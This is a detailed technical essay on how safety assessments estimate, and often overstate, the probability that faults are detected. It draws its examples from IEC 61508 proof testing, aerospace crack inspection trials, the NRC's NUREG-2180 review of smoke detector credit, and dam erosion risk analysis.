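The ceiling depends on the safe failure fraction, which is the combined rate of safe failures and detected dangerous failures divided by the total failure rate. The ceiling is lower for complex devices, meaning those with poorly understood failure modes, unpredictable behaviour under fault, or too little field data. It is higher if a second device can do the job when the first has failed.

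| Safe failure fraction | Simple device, no backup | Complex device, no backup | Complex device, one backup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 60% | Level 1 | Not allowed | Level 1 |
| 60% to below 90% | Level 2 | Level 1 | Level 2 |
| 90% to below 99% | Level 3 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
| 99% or more | Level 3 | Level 3 | Level 4 |

The designer of a complex device with a safe failure fraction of 85 per cent and no backup can claim only level 1, even if the device's calculated probability of failure on demand is 0.0005, which would normally be level 3. IEC acknowledges that a purely mathematical approach could give a higher level. The limit protects against errors in the mathematics, including overconfident coverage figures. It also removes most of the incentive to claim perfection, because a device with a fraction of 100 per cent has the same limit as one with 99 per cent, and neither can reach level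 4 without a backup.

False shutdowns improve a device's safe failure fraction, which is a flaw in the measure. Suppose the gas detector with 74 per cent coverage also has 1,000 safe failures per billion hours. Its safe failure fraction is 1,740 out of 2,000, or 87 per cent. If a redesign adds 3,000 false shutdowns per billion hours, the fraction rises to 4,740 out of 5,000, or about 95 per cent. The detector, a complex device without a backup, then moves from level 1 to level 2, though its self-tests still detect only 74 per cent of dangerous failures.

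Under the first edition, designers could count failures toward the fraction even if they had no effect on safety or production. Hauge and colleagues leave these failures out and report that the committee draft for the second edition proposed the same change.

### What happens after a self-test finds a fault

IEC notes that the coverage calculations assume the system operates safely once a self-test has found a dangerous fault. Some devices then shut the plant down automatically. Others only raise an alarm, and Hauge and colleagues stress that an operator then has to respond.

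Delay in repairing detected failures can matter more than the coverage of the self-tests. Suppose a device suffers dangerous failures at a rate of 10⁻⁵ per hour, about one every 11 years, and its self-tests detect 90 per cent of them. Detected failures put the device out of action about 0.007 per cent of the time if staff repair each one within 8 hours, but about 0.65 per cent if they take 30 days. The undetected 10 per cent of failures, with a perfect manual test once a year, would disable the device about 0.44 per cent of the time. Fault insertion cannot check an assumption of prompt repair, because repair time depends on the staff.

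People can also find faults that self-tests miss, for example when a control-room operator notices a frozen reading. IEC's diagnostic coverage excludes such chance discoveries, but Hauge and colleagues include them in a broader coverage figure. They warn that the benefit is smaller where few or no staff are present. The same transmitter could therefore have higher coverage on a busy platform than on the seabed, so a figure from one shouldn't be used to assess the other.

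### Periodic tests and the cost of missing a few faults

Faults that the self-tests miss stay hidden until the device is needed or a technician performs a periodic manual test, called a proof test. Lundteigen and Rausand, in *Testing and Maintenance*, define proof test coverage, C, as the probability that the test reveals a hidden dangerous fault, given that the fault is present when the test begins.

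Let λ be the rate of hidden dangerous failures and T the time between tests. If every test is perfect, a failure that occurs at a random moment stays hidden for T/2 on average. The device is then not working for a fraction λT/2 of the time, which is its average probability of failure on demand.

For imperfect tests, Rausand and Lundteigen, in *Imperfect Proof-Testing*, divide the failures into two groups. Those that the test can reveal occur at rate Cλ and stay hidden for T/2 on average. Those that it can't reveal occur at rate (1 − C)λ and stay hidden until the owner replaces or fully overhauls the device. If that happens after a service life L, they last for L/2 on average. The average probability of failure on demand is therefore approximately:

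C × λT/2 + (1 − C) × λL/2

The approximation works when λL is small. It ignores repair time and assumes that demands are equally likely at any moment.

Suppose λ is 10⁻⁶ per hour, the part of the previous example's 10⁻⁵ that self-tests with 90 per cent coverage miss. Technicians test the device once a year, and it stays in service for 15 years.

| Proof test coverage C | From failures the test reveals | From failures the test misses | Average probability of failure on demand | Level |
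|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0044 | 0 | 0.0044 | 2 |
| 0.99 | 0.0043 | 0.0007 | 0.0050 | 2 |
| 0.95 | 0.0042 | 0.0033 | 0.0074 | 2 |
| 0.90 | 0.0039 | 0.0066 | 0.0105 | 1 |
| 0.80 | 0.0035 | 0.0131 | 0.0166 | 1 |

At a coverage of 0.90, the 10% of failures that the test misses contribute more to the risk than the 90% it reveals, because each missed failure lasts 15 times as long. In this example, assuming perfect tests raises the device's rating by one safety level. The assumption changes the risk by a factor of only 2.4, compared with a factor of ten between the limits of neighbouring levels, but that is enough to cross the limit at 0.01. The device needs a C of about 0.91 to stay in level 2, so a disagreement over one or two percentage points could decide which level its owner may claim.

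More frequent testing helps only with failures the test can reveal. At a C of 0.90, monthly tests would bring the average down to about 0.0069, back into level 2. But at 0.80, the missed failures alone contribute 0.013, so the device would stay at level 1 even if technicians tested it every day. To return to level 2, the owner would need a better test or an earlier replacement.

The average also hides an increase over time. In the first year a device with a C of 0.90 does as well as one with perfect tests, because no missed faults have accumulated yet. Its yearly average passes 0.01 in the eighth year and reaches about 0.017 in the fifteenth. An owner therefore can't tell from the early record which assumption is correct, and the device performs worst in later years, after people have come to trust it.

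### Why proof tests miss faults

Proof tests usually use a substitute for the real event. Lundteigen and Rausand note, for example, that starting a fire on an offshore platform to test its fire detectors is undesirable. Technicians can also follow a poor procedure or introduce new faults while testing.

Hauge and colleagues give several examples of tests that check only part of what a device must do. A technician may check a gas detector by feeding test gas through a special port, which won't reveal that dirt has blocked the main openings. Applying pressure directly to a transmitter's diaphragm won't show whether the pressure in the pipe can reach it. A valve may close during a routine test but lack the force to close against the high pressure of an emergency. Each test can pass every year for 15 years without providing any evidence about the part it doesn't check.

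Hauge and colleagues call these faults test-independent failures and usually model them by adding a fixed probability to λT/2 instead of using a coverage factor. Lundteigen and Rausand, in *Calculation of PFD using PDS method*, see no general rule for choosing between the two approaches, but the cause of the fault is a reasonable guide. If 1 detector in 200 is installed in the wrong place, the right correction is a constant 0.005, and fitting a new detector in the same spot won't reduce it. If a valve gradually develops a leak that the test can't find, the probability grows with age, as in the formula with C.

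Data from actual shutdowns can better reflect real conditions, because valves have to close against the pressure in the plant. Hauge and colleagues think records from these shutdowns could replace some manual tests, provided they contain the same information as the tests and the owner separately tests whatever the shutdown didn't activate.

### Where perfect detection enters unnoticed

An analyst who uses λT/2 on its own in a safety case implicitly assumes that tests find every fault, because λT/2 is the full formula with coverage, C, set to 1. Hauge and colleagues say that analysts often assume in reliability analyses that a functional test detects 100 per cent of failures. The short formula has no symbol for coverage, so a reviewer can easily miss the assumption even after checking every input.

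exida's *How to Calculate Proof Test Coverage* makes this criticism of the simplified equations in Part 6 of IEC 61508, which it describes as being for information only. exida sells analyses of proof test coverage, so it has an interest in the point, but IEC (2010) also presents the calculation method in that part as an example technique. An engineer who copies the equations into a safety case can't cite the standard as evidence that the tests are perfect.

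Using the full formula doesn't guarantee a well-founded value for C. The trade publisher Oil & Gas IQ says it is common and accepted for engineers to assume a coverage factor early in a project, before the test procedure is written, but that they must confirm before the plant starts up that the finished procedure achieves it. If nobody does, the calculation relies on an assumed coverage instead of one based on the actual test.

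Software settings can hide assumptions about detection. PTC's *Monitors*, a help page for a program that builds fault trees (diagrams tracing an accident back to combinations of failures), explains two of these settings. The first is the percentage of failures that a monitor detects. If left blank, it defaults to zero, which is safer than the default of 0.9 in HyRAM+. The second is the detection method. Choosing "Self Checking" sets the monitor's failure rate to zero, so the monitor is always available. If the analyst also sets the detection percentage to 100, the program treats the monitored failure as never hidden.

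In a rough calculation, a monitor's coverage affects the time spent with an undetected fault more than the monitor's own failure rate does. Suppose a component fails at 10⁻⁶ per hour and technicians check it perfectly once a year. Without a monitor, it has an undetected fault 0.44 per cent of the time. A monitor that never fails and detects 95 per cent of faults reduces this to 0.022 per cent. If the monitor detects every fault but fails independently at the same rate as the component, and is also checked perfectly once a year, the figure is about 0.001 per cent. If the monitor detects every fault and never fails, it is zero.

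In this example, entering a detection percentage of 100 instead of 95 reduces the calculated risk far more than assuming that the monitor never breaks down. The percentage needs closer review than the "Self Checking" setting, even though that setting looks more like an assumption of perfection. An analyst can support a low monitor failure rate with ordinary reliability data, but a detection percentage of 100 requires a complete list of the component's failures and evidence that the monitor detects each of them.

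## What trials of a detector can and cannot show

Engineers can measure a detection probability directly if they can produce the events the monitor is supposed to detect. They present a set of these events to the monitor and count how many it reports. Aerospace engineers have done this for decades with cracks in metal. The same statistics apply to tests of smoke detectors and to the tests in which developers use synthetic attacks to evaluate monitors of AI agents.

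### Cracks of known size

One way inspectors look for cracks without damaging a part is fluorescent penetrant inspection. A technician coats the part with a glowing dye, cleans the surface, and looks under ultraviolet light for dye seeping back out of a crack. To test such a method, engineers grow cracks in metal specimens by loading them repeatedly. They measure the cracks, mix in some uncracked specimens, and give the set to inspectors.

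Long cracks are easier to find than short ones, so the result is a curve of detection probability, p, against crack length. In a common form of the curve, the odds of detection, p/(1 − p), rise as a power of the length. Suppose that inspectors find half of all 1-millimetre cracks and that the odds rise with the cube of the length:

| Crack length | Odds of detection | Detection probability p |
|---|---|---|
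| 0.5 mm | 1 to 8 | 0.11 |
| 1 mm | 1 to 1 | 0.50 |
| 2 mm | 8 to 1 | 0.89 |
| 3 mm | 27 to 1 | 0.964 |
| 5 mm | 125 to 1 | 0.992 |

This curve reaches 0.90 at about 2.1 millimetres. But the engineers estimated it from a limited number of specimens, so the true curve may be lower. They calculate a second, lower curve by a method that would overstate the true p in no more than about 5 per cent of such trials. The lower curve might not reach 0.90 until 2.6 millimetres. Engineers call that length a90/95, the crack size that an inspection detects with 90 per cent probability at 95 per cent confidence.

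The US Department of Defense's handbook for these trials, MIL-HDBK-1823A, recommends at least 60 cracked sites when the inspector reports only "found" or "not found", and at least 40 when an instrument gives a signal whose size engineers can analyse. NASA's standard for metal parts whose fracture could be catastrophic, NASA-STD-5009, requires inspections to meet the 90/95 criterion.

Designers then tend to treat a90/95 as the longest crack that an inspection could miss. They calculate how long a crack of that size would take to become dangerous and schedule the next inspection before then. This in effect assumes perfect detection of every longer crack, although the trial supports only a 90 per cent chance of detection at that length. Designers can reduce the risk by scheduling two or more inspections before the crack would become dangerous, but this helps less if the same feature of the part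 hides the crack each time.

### What a run without misses supports

A simpler trial uses cracks of one size and asks whether the inspector finds all of them. If the true detection probability is p and the trials are independent, the chance of n detections in n trials is pⁿ. The 95 per cent lower bound is the value of p at which a run this good would happen only 5 per cent of the time. Setting pⁿ = 0.05 gives:

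lower bound on p = 0.05^(1/n)

For n = 29 the bound is 0.902, which is why 29 detections out of 29 is a well-known way to demonstrate 90/95. Higher claims need far more trials:

| Detection probability to support | Trials needed, with no misses |
|---|---|
| 0.90 | 29 |
| 0.99 | 299 |
| 0.999 | 2,995 |
| 1 | No finite number is enough |

As an approximation, n trials without a miss support an upper bound of 3/n on the miss probability, so lowering the bound tenfold takes about ten times as many trials. The bound approaches zero as n grows but never reaches it, so trials alone cannot establish perfect detection.

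A detector can miss once and still meet 90/95 if there are at least 46 trials, or twice if there are at least 61. The engineers have to choose the number of trials in advance, or at least count all of them. An inspection method with a true p of exactly 0.90 has a 4.7 per cent chance of scoring 29 out of 29. If a team repeats the test up to ten times and reports only a success, that chance rises to about 38 per cent.

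The test can also reject good inspectors. An inspector who finds 98 per cent of cracks has about a 44 per cent chance of missing at least one of 29. A failed test therefore doesn't prove that p is below 0.90.

### When the bound applies

The formula assumes that the trials are independent. If three inspectors examine the same set of cracks, they produce 30 results from only ten cracks. If those cracks were unusually visible, all three inspectors would score higher than they would on typical cracks, and the 29-trial bound would be stronger than the specimens can support.

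The test events also have to resemble real events. Suppose a detector catches all 2,995 test events, but a tenth of real events are of a kind the test left out, and the detector misses all of them. Its detection probability in use is then at most 0.90, and another million trials of the same kind would not reveal this. The bound covers only the uncertainty from a limited number of trials, not the error from unrepresentative test events.

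Finally, the people being tested must not know the answers. An inspector who knows that every specimen is cracked can score 29 out of 29 without looking. Including uncracked specimens prevents this and lets the engineers measure the false alarm rate. It is harder to hide the trial itself. Inspectors in a trial expect cracks and may look more carefully than they would in a repair shop, where they may go years without seeing a crack in a particular part.

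### Cracks that inspectors missed in service

In July 1989, a fan disk in the tail engine of United Airlines Flight 232 broke apart. The fragments disabled the hydraulic controls, and the crash landing at Sioux City, Iowa, killed more than 110 of the 296 people on board. The National Transportation Safety Board found that a fatigue crack had grown from a defect in the titanium. United had inspected the disk with fluorescent penetrant 760 flights earlier, when the crack was nearly half an inch long on the surface.

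A crack of that length should have been easy to find. The Board blamed the airline's engine shop for paying too little attention to the human limits of inspection. It thought the inspector might not have turned the disk to see the area hidden by the cable it hung from. Inspectors also had little reason to expect a crack in that part. A laboratory curve based on small, fully visible specimens would not reflect either problem.

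One miss can't show that a detection probability was wrong, since even at p = 0.99 an inspector will miss about one crack in a hundred. Better evidence comes from a 1970s US Air Force study nicknamed "Have Cracks, Will Travel". The Air Force sent cracked pieces of aircraft structure around its bases and depots, where about 300 technicians inspected them. The technicians were less reliable than the Air Force had assumed in its rules for safe design. They also knew they were taking part in a study, so ordinary inspections may have been worse.

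### An assumed credit for smoke detectors

Nuclear regulators faced a similar question about smoke detectors. An overheated electrical part may smoulder for some time before it bursts into flames, and a sensitive enough detector can give staff time to respond. Many of these very early warning detectors are aspirating, meaning they draw air through pipes to a central unit that checks it for smoke. Owners of several US nuclear plants wanted their fire risk assessments to account for this benefit.

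The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) allowed them to do so in an interim position, FAQ 08-0046. *Closure of National Fire Protection Association 805 Frequently Asked Question 08-0046* (Klein, 2009) set out an event tree and default values for aspirating detectors inside electrical cabinets of 250 volts or less. The detector fails to give an alert with probability 0.01. If it does give an alert, the probability that staff fail to station a trained person at the right cabinet is 0.01, or 0.005 if the detector identifies the individual cabinet. The probability that this person then fails to control a fire before it damages anything outside the cabinet is 0.001.

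Ignoring any help from the ordinary fire brigade, the chance of damage outside the cabinet is:

0.01 + (0.99 × 0.01) + (0.99 × 0.99 × 0.001) = 0.021

That is nearly a fiftyfold reduction in risk, and the detector and the first responder account for almost all of the remaining 2 per cent.

The calculation depends on two generous assumptions. One is that every fire smoulders long enough to give a useful warning. Klein let analysts assume that no parts fail too quickly for this if an inspection of the cabinet found no fast-acting components, such as cooling fans or motor-driven timers. If the inspection found some, analysts could use their share of all the parts, which was 0.074 for 2 parts among 27. The probabilities for the human response also assumed at least an hour of warning. Klein acknowledged that there was little useful data on how long parts smoulder, and that the few detector tests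 cited by the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), an industry research body, did not cover this.

The other, less obvious assumption in the interim credit was perfect detection by any working detector. The 0.01 covered detectors that were broken or out of service, but the credit had no term for a working detector that failed to detect the smoke.

### What the smoke tests found

The NRC commissioned research to check the interim position, and the results appeared seven years later as *Determining the Effectiveness, Limitations, and Operator Response for Very Early Warning Fire Detection Systems* (Taylor, Cooper and colleagues, 2016), a report usually known by its number, NUREG-2180. The research combined laboratory tests with plant visits, records of past fires and an analysis of how staff respond.

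In the tests, researchers at the National Institute of Standards and Technology attached wires, circuit boards and terminal blocks to a metal bar and heated them slowly, over 15 minutes to 4 hours, to temperatures at which they could catch fire. They did this in a small instrument cabinet, in large cabinets from an unfinished nuclear plant, and in mock-ups inside two rooms. They tested five aspirating detectors, one sensitive "spot" detector (the ordinary ceiling-mounted shape), and two conventional types. A detector succeeded if it responded before the smouldering stage ended.

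Taylor and colleagues estimated these miss probabilities:

| Detector | Inside a cabinet, little or no forced airflow | Inside a cabinet, strong forced airflow | On the ceiling of a room |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aspirating, cloud chamber | 0.0027 | 0.019 | 0.32 |
| Aspirating, light-scattering, type 1 | 0.53 | No data | No data |
| Aspirating, light-scattering, type 2 | 0.19 | 0.37 | 0.11 |
| Sensitive spot detector | 0.26 | No data | 0.57 |
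| Conventional ionisation | 0.10 | 0.79 | 0.81 |
| Conventional photoelectric | 0.77 | No data | 0.87 |

The label "very early warning" was a poor guide to performance. In cabinets with little airflow, a conventional ionisation detector was less likely to miss smoke than either light-scattering type. In strong airflow, which dilutes smoke, its miss probability rose from 0.10 to 0.79. Testing it only in low airflow would therefore have overestimated its detection probability in a ventilated cabinet more than fourfold. But the two figures come from different sets of experiments, so the detector's surroundings may not explain all of the difference between them.

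Cloud-chamber detectors, which make smoke particles visible by condensing water on them, did best inside cabinets. Taylor and colleagues estimated their miss probability at 0.0027, which is what their Bayesian formula gives for no misses in about 185 trials. The estimate is above zero because the formula in effect adds half a miss and half a detection to the results. They gave 0.010 as the upper end of the likely range. The simpler bound for runs without misses gives a maximum of about 0.016 for 185 trials.

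In strong airflow, the estimate of 0.019 matches about 25 trials without a miss, which would be too few to demonstrate 90/95. The table's second-best figure is therefore based on fairly little evidence. Many of the trials also repeated the same materials and heating times, so they are less informative than the same number of unrelated fires.

### From an alert to a person at the cabinet

The tests did not include the staff who would have to respond. Taylor and colleagues estimated the staff's performance from interviews, plant procedures and standard methods for human error. They put the chance that the control room fails to send someone at 1 in 10,000. The person sent would reach the cabinet 3 to 10 minutes after the alert, so the chance of arriving too late depends on how long the part keeps smouldering.

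For a conventional ionisation detector, the calculation ran as follows:

| Time left after the alarm | Share of cases | Assigned chance of failure | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 8 minutes | 0.10 | 0.1 | 0.0100 |
| 8 to 30 minutes | 0.23 | 0.03 | 0.0069 |
| 30 minutes to about an hour | 0.22 | 0.001 | 0.0002 |
| More than about an hour | 0.45 | 0.0001 | 0.00005 |
| Total | 1 | | 0.017 |

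The total is about 0.0005 for cloud-chamber detectors, which respond earlier, and 0.046 for light-scattering ones. The analysts assigned the failure chances in the third column by comparing the time available with the time needed, not by timing real staff in drills. When they assumed someone would always arrive within five minutes, the total for the ionisation detector fell from 0.017 to about 0.001. A plant could therefore learn a good deal by timing its own staff.

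### The new numbers

Laboratory tests could show whether a detector detects smoke from a wire heated for an hour, but not how often real faults smoulder for that long, because the researchers chose the heating times. Taylor and colleagues used records of fires at nuclear plants to estimate that frequency.

Two NRC reviewers sorted the fires by whether the fault had probably smouldered for at least 30 minutes. Of 13 serious fires in low-voltage control cabinets, they judged that 6 had probably smouldered that long and 2 had not, and they could not classify the other 5. From these counts, they estimated that 28 per cent of such fires give too little warning. Their estimate for fires in cabinets that distribute power was 50 per cent.

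The records also cast doubt on whether an inspector could identify the fast-acting parts by looking. In one plant, a turbine relay caught fire three minutes after it failed, although Klein had listed relays among the parts that degrade slowly. In another, a fire began within seconds because someone had connected a pump's pressure switch wrongly.

The inputs for a cloud-chamber detector inside a low-voltage cabinet changed as follows:

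| Probability that | Interim position, 2009 | NUREG-2180, 2016 |
|---|---|---|
| The fire gives too little warning | 0 | 0.28 |
| The detector is broken or out of service | 0.01 | 0.0036 |
| A working detector misses the smoke | No term | 0.0027 |
| Nobody reaches the cabinet in time | 0.01 or 0.005 | About 0.0006 |
| The person there fails to stop the fire spreading | 0.001 | 0.02 |

Three of the five inputs have little effect on the result, and two of those three improved. The detectors were more reliable than the interim position had assumed, but the estimate left out the long periods of downtime some plants had when they first installed them.

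Taylor and colleagues worked through an example in which a fire in a bank of ten low-voltage cabinets would damage a cable outside after 12 minutes. They assumed that damage was certain without detection. A cloud-chamber detector reduced the probability of damage to 0.11, or by a factor of 9.4. A conventional ionisation detector reduced it by a factor of 5.9, and the weaker light-scattering type by a factor of 4.6. On the ceiling of a room, very early warning detectors did only slightly better than ordinary ones, partly because the analysis assumed by default that staff would not find the right cabinet in time.

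These factors include the work of the ordinary fire brigade, so they aren't directly comparable with the fiftyfold reduction above. Using the interim values in the same example, with the same brigade, gives a chance of damage of about 0.014 and a factor of about 70. The new credit for the best detector was therefore roughly a seventh of the old one.

About four-fifths of the remaining risk comes from fires that start too quickly to give a warning. Even if the cloud-chamber detector never broke down or missed any smoke, the factor would rise only from 9.4 to a little under 10, so whether the detector is perfect matters little in this case.

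The estimate of 28 per cent, however, matters a great deal, and it rests on only eight classifiable fires. Its published range is 8 to 54 per cent. The reduction factor would be about 21 at the lower end and about 6 at the upper end. The roughly 185 successful tests of the detector do not narrow that range.

### What became of the old credit

On 1 July 2016, the NRC told the industry that it would retire its interim position, FAQ 08-0046, from 29 July. It published the final report, NUREG-2180, that December. The Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade association, objected. In *Industry Response to the July 1, 2016 Letter*, Anderson (2016) argued that the new method was incomplete and did not match operating experience. She also warned that plants would have less reason to install and maintain the detectors if the detectors received little credit in the risk assessment.

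That last point is a reasonable concern about incentives, but it isn't evidence that the detectors work better than they did in the tests. The complaint about incompleteness is stronger, because the general calculation includes the benefit of putting out a fire early but not that of cutting the power before a fire starts, which would be the best outcome. A plant can claim credit for cutting the power early only by analysing its own procedures and staff in detail.

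The industry also asked for a panel of experts to estimate how long faults smoulder, but the NRC refused in October 2016. The NRC's *Response to Letter Regarding Industry Tabletop Pilot Exercise of Draft NUREG-2180* explains that in risk assessment "use of data is preferable over judgment". It adds that a different estimate of the smouldering time would hardly affect the result, because the human error probabilities that depend on that time have little influence.

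This is correct for the human errors, at least with a cloud-chamber detector. But smouldering time also determines the share of fires that count as giving at least 30 minutes of warning, and that share affects the result more than any other input in the example. The reviewers had to classify the fires by judgement, and they left 5 of the 13 undecided. More detailed fire records would be the best remedy, and NUREG-2180 includes a form for collecting them. The method has remained in use, and NRC (2024), a supplement prepared with EPRI, connects it to newer methods for modelling cabinet fires.

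## Expert judgement where no detection data exist

When the nuclear industry asked for a panel of experts to estimate how long faults smoulder, the NRC could refuse because it had records of real fires. Dam owners often have no comparable records. Dams rarely fail, they differ in soil, shape and age, and nobody would start a leak in a working dam to test whether the caretaker notices it. Engineers still need a value for the chance that someone will notice a problem in time, so they estimate it by judgement.

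### How an earth dam erodes from the inside

Internal erosion begins when water seeping through an earth dam, or the ground beneath it, carries soil out. This can open a channel that lets in more water, which removes more soil, until the dam collapses. Internal erosion caused about half the failures of large embankment dams built between 1800 and 1986, according to the Bureau of Reclamation's *Internal Erosion Risks for Embankments and Foundations* (2019), a chapter of *Best Practices in Dam and Levee Safety Risk Analysis*. The Bureau and the U.S. Army Corps of Engineers, both federal agencies, produced that manual for their own staff.

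The Bureau of Reclamation's training slides give a typical event tree. The reservoir reaches a critical level, erosion starts, and no filter at the exit holds the soil back. The soil then supports a roof over the channel, nothing upstream restricts the flow, and no loose material washes in to plug the channel. The next branch is "unsuccessful detection and intervention", followed by breach.

Teams can estimate detection and intervention separately, but they usually combine them in a single branch near the end of the tree. They may also count earlier opportunities to intervene in that branch.

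The Bureau has data on how often erosion starts. Its dams have operated for a combined total of nearly 15,000 years, and it estimates from past incidents that erosion starts in a dam's foundation 2 to 6 times per 1,000 dam-years.

The record is much less helpful for the human branch. The Bureau has had about 100 internal erosion incidents, and only one, at Teton Dam in Idaho, led to a breach. The event tree needs the chance that intervention fails when the dam would otherwise breach. This could be higher than 1 per cent, because many of the other incidents might have stopped by themselves. The failure rate would be 5 per cent if 20 of the 100 incidents would have ended in a breach without intervention, and 50 per cent if only two would have. The record also leaves out erosion that stopped before anyone noticed it.

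### From reasons to a number

A team estimating this branch first considers how visible a leak would be. Muddy water is hard to spot if coarse rockfill covers the downstream slope or a pond lies at the foot of the dam. People have discovered most incidents by seeing sinkholes, heavy seepage or sand boils (small cones of soil pushed up by escaping water), and few through routine instrument readings. The Bureau of Reclamation therefore tells teams to ask how remote the dam is, how often staff visit, how close the public gets, and whether local police and park rangers know what to look for.

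The team also considers how people could respond to a leak once they find it. A small outlet cannot lower a large reservoir quickly, and emergency repairs require equipment and materials nearby. Fast erosion leaves less time to notice the leak and act on it.

The team lists the factors that make failure more or less likely, decides which matter most, agrees on a range of probabilities and records its reasons for that range. Teams often choose a verbal rating first and then convert it into a number. On a typical scale, "unlikely" means 0.1 and "very unlikely" means 0.01, so choosing the second rating instead of the first cuts the calculated risk tenfold.

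A facilitator can prevent one confident person from deciding the result. Slides by the U.S. Army Corps of Engineers recommend training the experts to remove bias and dominance, and documenting the process well enough for outsiders to review it.

Unlike the HyRAM+ manual, the Bureau's guidance has no default for detection. For another branch, whether a soil can support a roof, it publishes probabilities from past research but tells teams to use them to inform their discussion, not directly as estimates. If a team concludes that intervention is very likely to succeed, it should highlight this in its report, because the people operating the dam need to know. For example, an estimate that assumed weekly walks along the dam would no longer apply if the owner cut them to once a month.

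### The Salton Sea event trees

The Bureau of Reclamation's *Restoration of the Salton Sea* (2007) contains event trees for embankments proposed for a salt lake in California. The engineering firm Kleinfelder prepared them. One tree concerns erosion beneath a rockfill dam under normal conditions, without an earthquake:

| Branch | Range | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| The stiff lake deposits contain a pocket of silty sand | 0.0005 to 0.01 | 0.00525 |
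| They contain a small isolated hole | 0.001 to 0.07 | 0.0355 |
| Water flows fast enough to start erosion | 0.1 to 0.7 | 0.40 |
| Nothing limits the erosion | 0.001 to 0.01 | 0.0055 |
| Intervention fails | 0.2 to 0.9 | 0.55 |

Multiplying the means gives a failure probability of about 2.3 in 10 million per year.

The probability that intervention fails ranges from 20 to 90 per cent, so people could save the dam in 10 to 80 per cent of cases. Although wide, this is the narrowest of the five ranges in relative terms. Its upper end is 4.5 times its lower end, compared with 70 times for the isolated hole. Taking the lowest value on every branch gives a failure probability of 1 in 100 billion per year, and taking the highest gives about 4 in a million, which is more than 400,000 times as high. Most of that uncertainty would remain even if we knew exactly how well people detect leaks.

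For erosion through the body of a sand dam, the analysts put the chance of failed intervention at 0.10 under normal conditions and at 0.30, 0.50 and 0.75 after earthquakes of increasing strength. The increase makes sense, since a strong earthquake could damage roads and leave staff with many other emergencies. For erosion beneath the dam, however, the analysts used 0.70 at every level of shaking. A reviewer could reasonably ask why the strength of the earthquake matters in only one case.

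### With and without intervention

The Bureau of Reclamation and the Corps advise teams that it is sometimes useful to estimate the risk both with and without intervention. The two estimates let the team see the benefit of intervention while "not masking the seriousness of the issue", and can also help an owner make the case for more monitoring.

The calculation without intervention assumes that intervention always fails. For the rockfill dam, the annual probability of failure rises from 2.3 to 4.1 in 10 million, so intervention cuts the calculated risk by about 45 per cent. For erosion through the sand dam, the probability rises about tenfold, from about 4 to 38 in 100 billion.

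The Bureau of Reclamation's *Governance and Guidelines* (2019) uses a guideline of 1 in 10,000 per year for the probability that a dam fails. Both failure modes remain far below this even without intervention, so that conclusion doesn't depend on the detection probability. The hydrogen analysts' leak size passed the same kind of test.

The result still depends on the other branches, and the estimates are suspiciously low. The sand dam figure corresponds to one failure in 26 billion years. Dams that survived their first five years fail from all causes at a rate of about 8 in 100,000 per year, roughly two million times higher. A modern design should do better than the average old dam, but the New South Wales Dam Safety Committee, quoted in the same guidance, has little confidence in any estimate below 1 in 100,000 per year.

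Estimates of detection matter more when the dam is closer to the guideline. Suppose a dam would fail with probability 1 in 2,000 per year if nobody intervened, and that it meets the guideline only if intervention fails no more than 20 per cent of the time. A team that estimates this failure rate at 5 to 40 per cent has not established whether the dam meets the guideline, and reporting only the midpoint would hide this.

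Some engineers think the probability of detection is close to zero in the most dangerous cases. Bridle (2019), in *Internal erosion workshop*, concludes that engineers cannot use surveillance and monitoring to anticipate the onset of internal erosion that leads to failure, and that failure then happens rapidly. He wants engineers to work out the critical water level and make any necessary repairs before a large flood.

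The Bureau's experience seems to contradict this, since many of its incidents developed over decades and the ones that were detected usually ended well. Both can be true, because erosion can advance in episodes, giving people several chances to see it, and then suddenly connect to the reservoir. Nearly all the historical failures through the body of a dam occurred when the water was within a metre of its previous record level or above it. A detection probability based on years of ordinary water levels could therefore be much too high for a flood.

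Some levees are also designed to depend on intervention. For these, the estimate without intervention shows what would happen if the flood crew did not arrive, which the owner should know before relying on the crew.

### Eleven experts on how fast a dam fails

A more formal way to use judgement is to test the experts and give more weight to those who do well. Brown and Aspinall (2004), in *Use of expert opinion elicitation to quantify the internal erosion process*, describe such an exercise for a UK government project on early detection in old embankment dams. Eleven experts attended its second workshop: seven from consultancies, two representing dam owners and two academics.

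The exercise had 74 questions. Each expert privately answered every question with a best estimate and a range intended to contain the true value 90 per cent of the time. Eleven were seed questions, whose answers the organisers knew but expected most experts not to know. The other 63 were about things such as the smallest leak that someone could detect on a dam whose grass is cut several times a year.

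The method, developed by Roger Cooke, scores each expert on calibration and informativeness. Calibration measures how well the expert's ranges match the correct answers across the seed questions, and informativeness is higher when the ranges are narrower. An expert's weight is proportional to the product of the two, provided that calibration is above a threshold. Brown and Aspinall illustrate it with two seed questions whose correct answers are both 50:

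| Expert | First answer: best estimate (range) | Second answer: best estimate (range) | Calibration | Informativeness | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35 (10 to 90) | 35 (15 to 80) | 0.36 | 0.12 | 0.05 |
| 2 | 50 (40 to 60) | 52 (45 to 58) | 0.36 | 1.27 | 0.52 |
| 3 | 25 (10 to 45) | 30 (15 to 55) | 0.18 | 0.60 | 0 |
| 4 | 90 (80 to 95) | 80 (75 to 85) | 0.007 | 1.60 | 0 |

The remaining weight of 0.43 goes to the group's pooled answer, which the method also scores as if it were another expert's. Expert 4 gives the narrowest ranges but gets no weight because both ranges miss the correct answers. Experts 1 and 2 have the same calibration because two questions are too few to distinguish them, although Expert 2's best estimates are closer to the correct answers.

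In the real exercise, the organisers set the threshold so that six of the eleven experts kept some weight. The experts had also rated one another at the first workshop, and these ratings often differed from the test scores. Some respected experts scored worse than their colleagues expected, while others scored much better. Choosing experts by reputation alone could therefore give the most influence to people who are poor at judging their own uncertainty.

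The test is limited because the organisers had difficulty finding suitable seed questions, and because someone who does well on questions with known answers may do worse on those without. Brown and Aspinall also thought most of the experts gave ranges that were too narrow, especially for quantities that vary by orders of magnitude. On one question about the speed of failure, no value fell within the ranges of more than four experts.

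The experts estimated how long a dam with a core of puddle clay (clay that builders wetted and worked until it was watertight) would take to fail after someone had detected internal erosion serious enough to call in an inspecting engineer. Their pooled best estimate was less than a day for the 2 per cent of dams that fail fastest and about four months or more for the 2 per cent that fail slowest.

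Of the 117 dam owners, engineers and research bodies who were sent a questionnaire, 19 described a total of 34 serious incidents and estimated how long each dam would have lasted without intervention. For 75 per cent of the incidents, they estimated more than four months.

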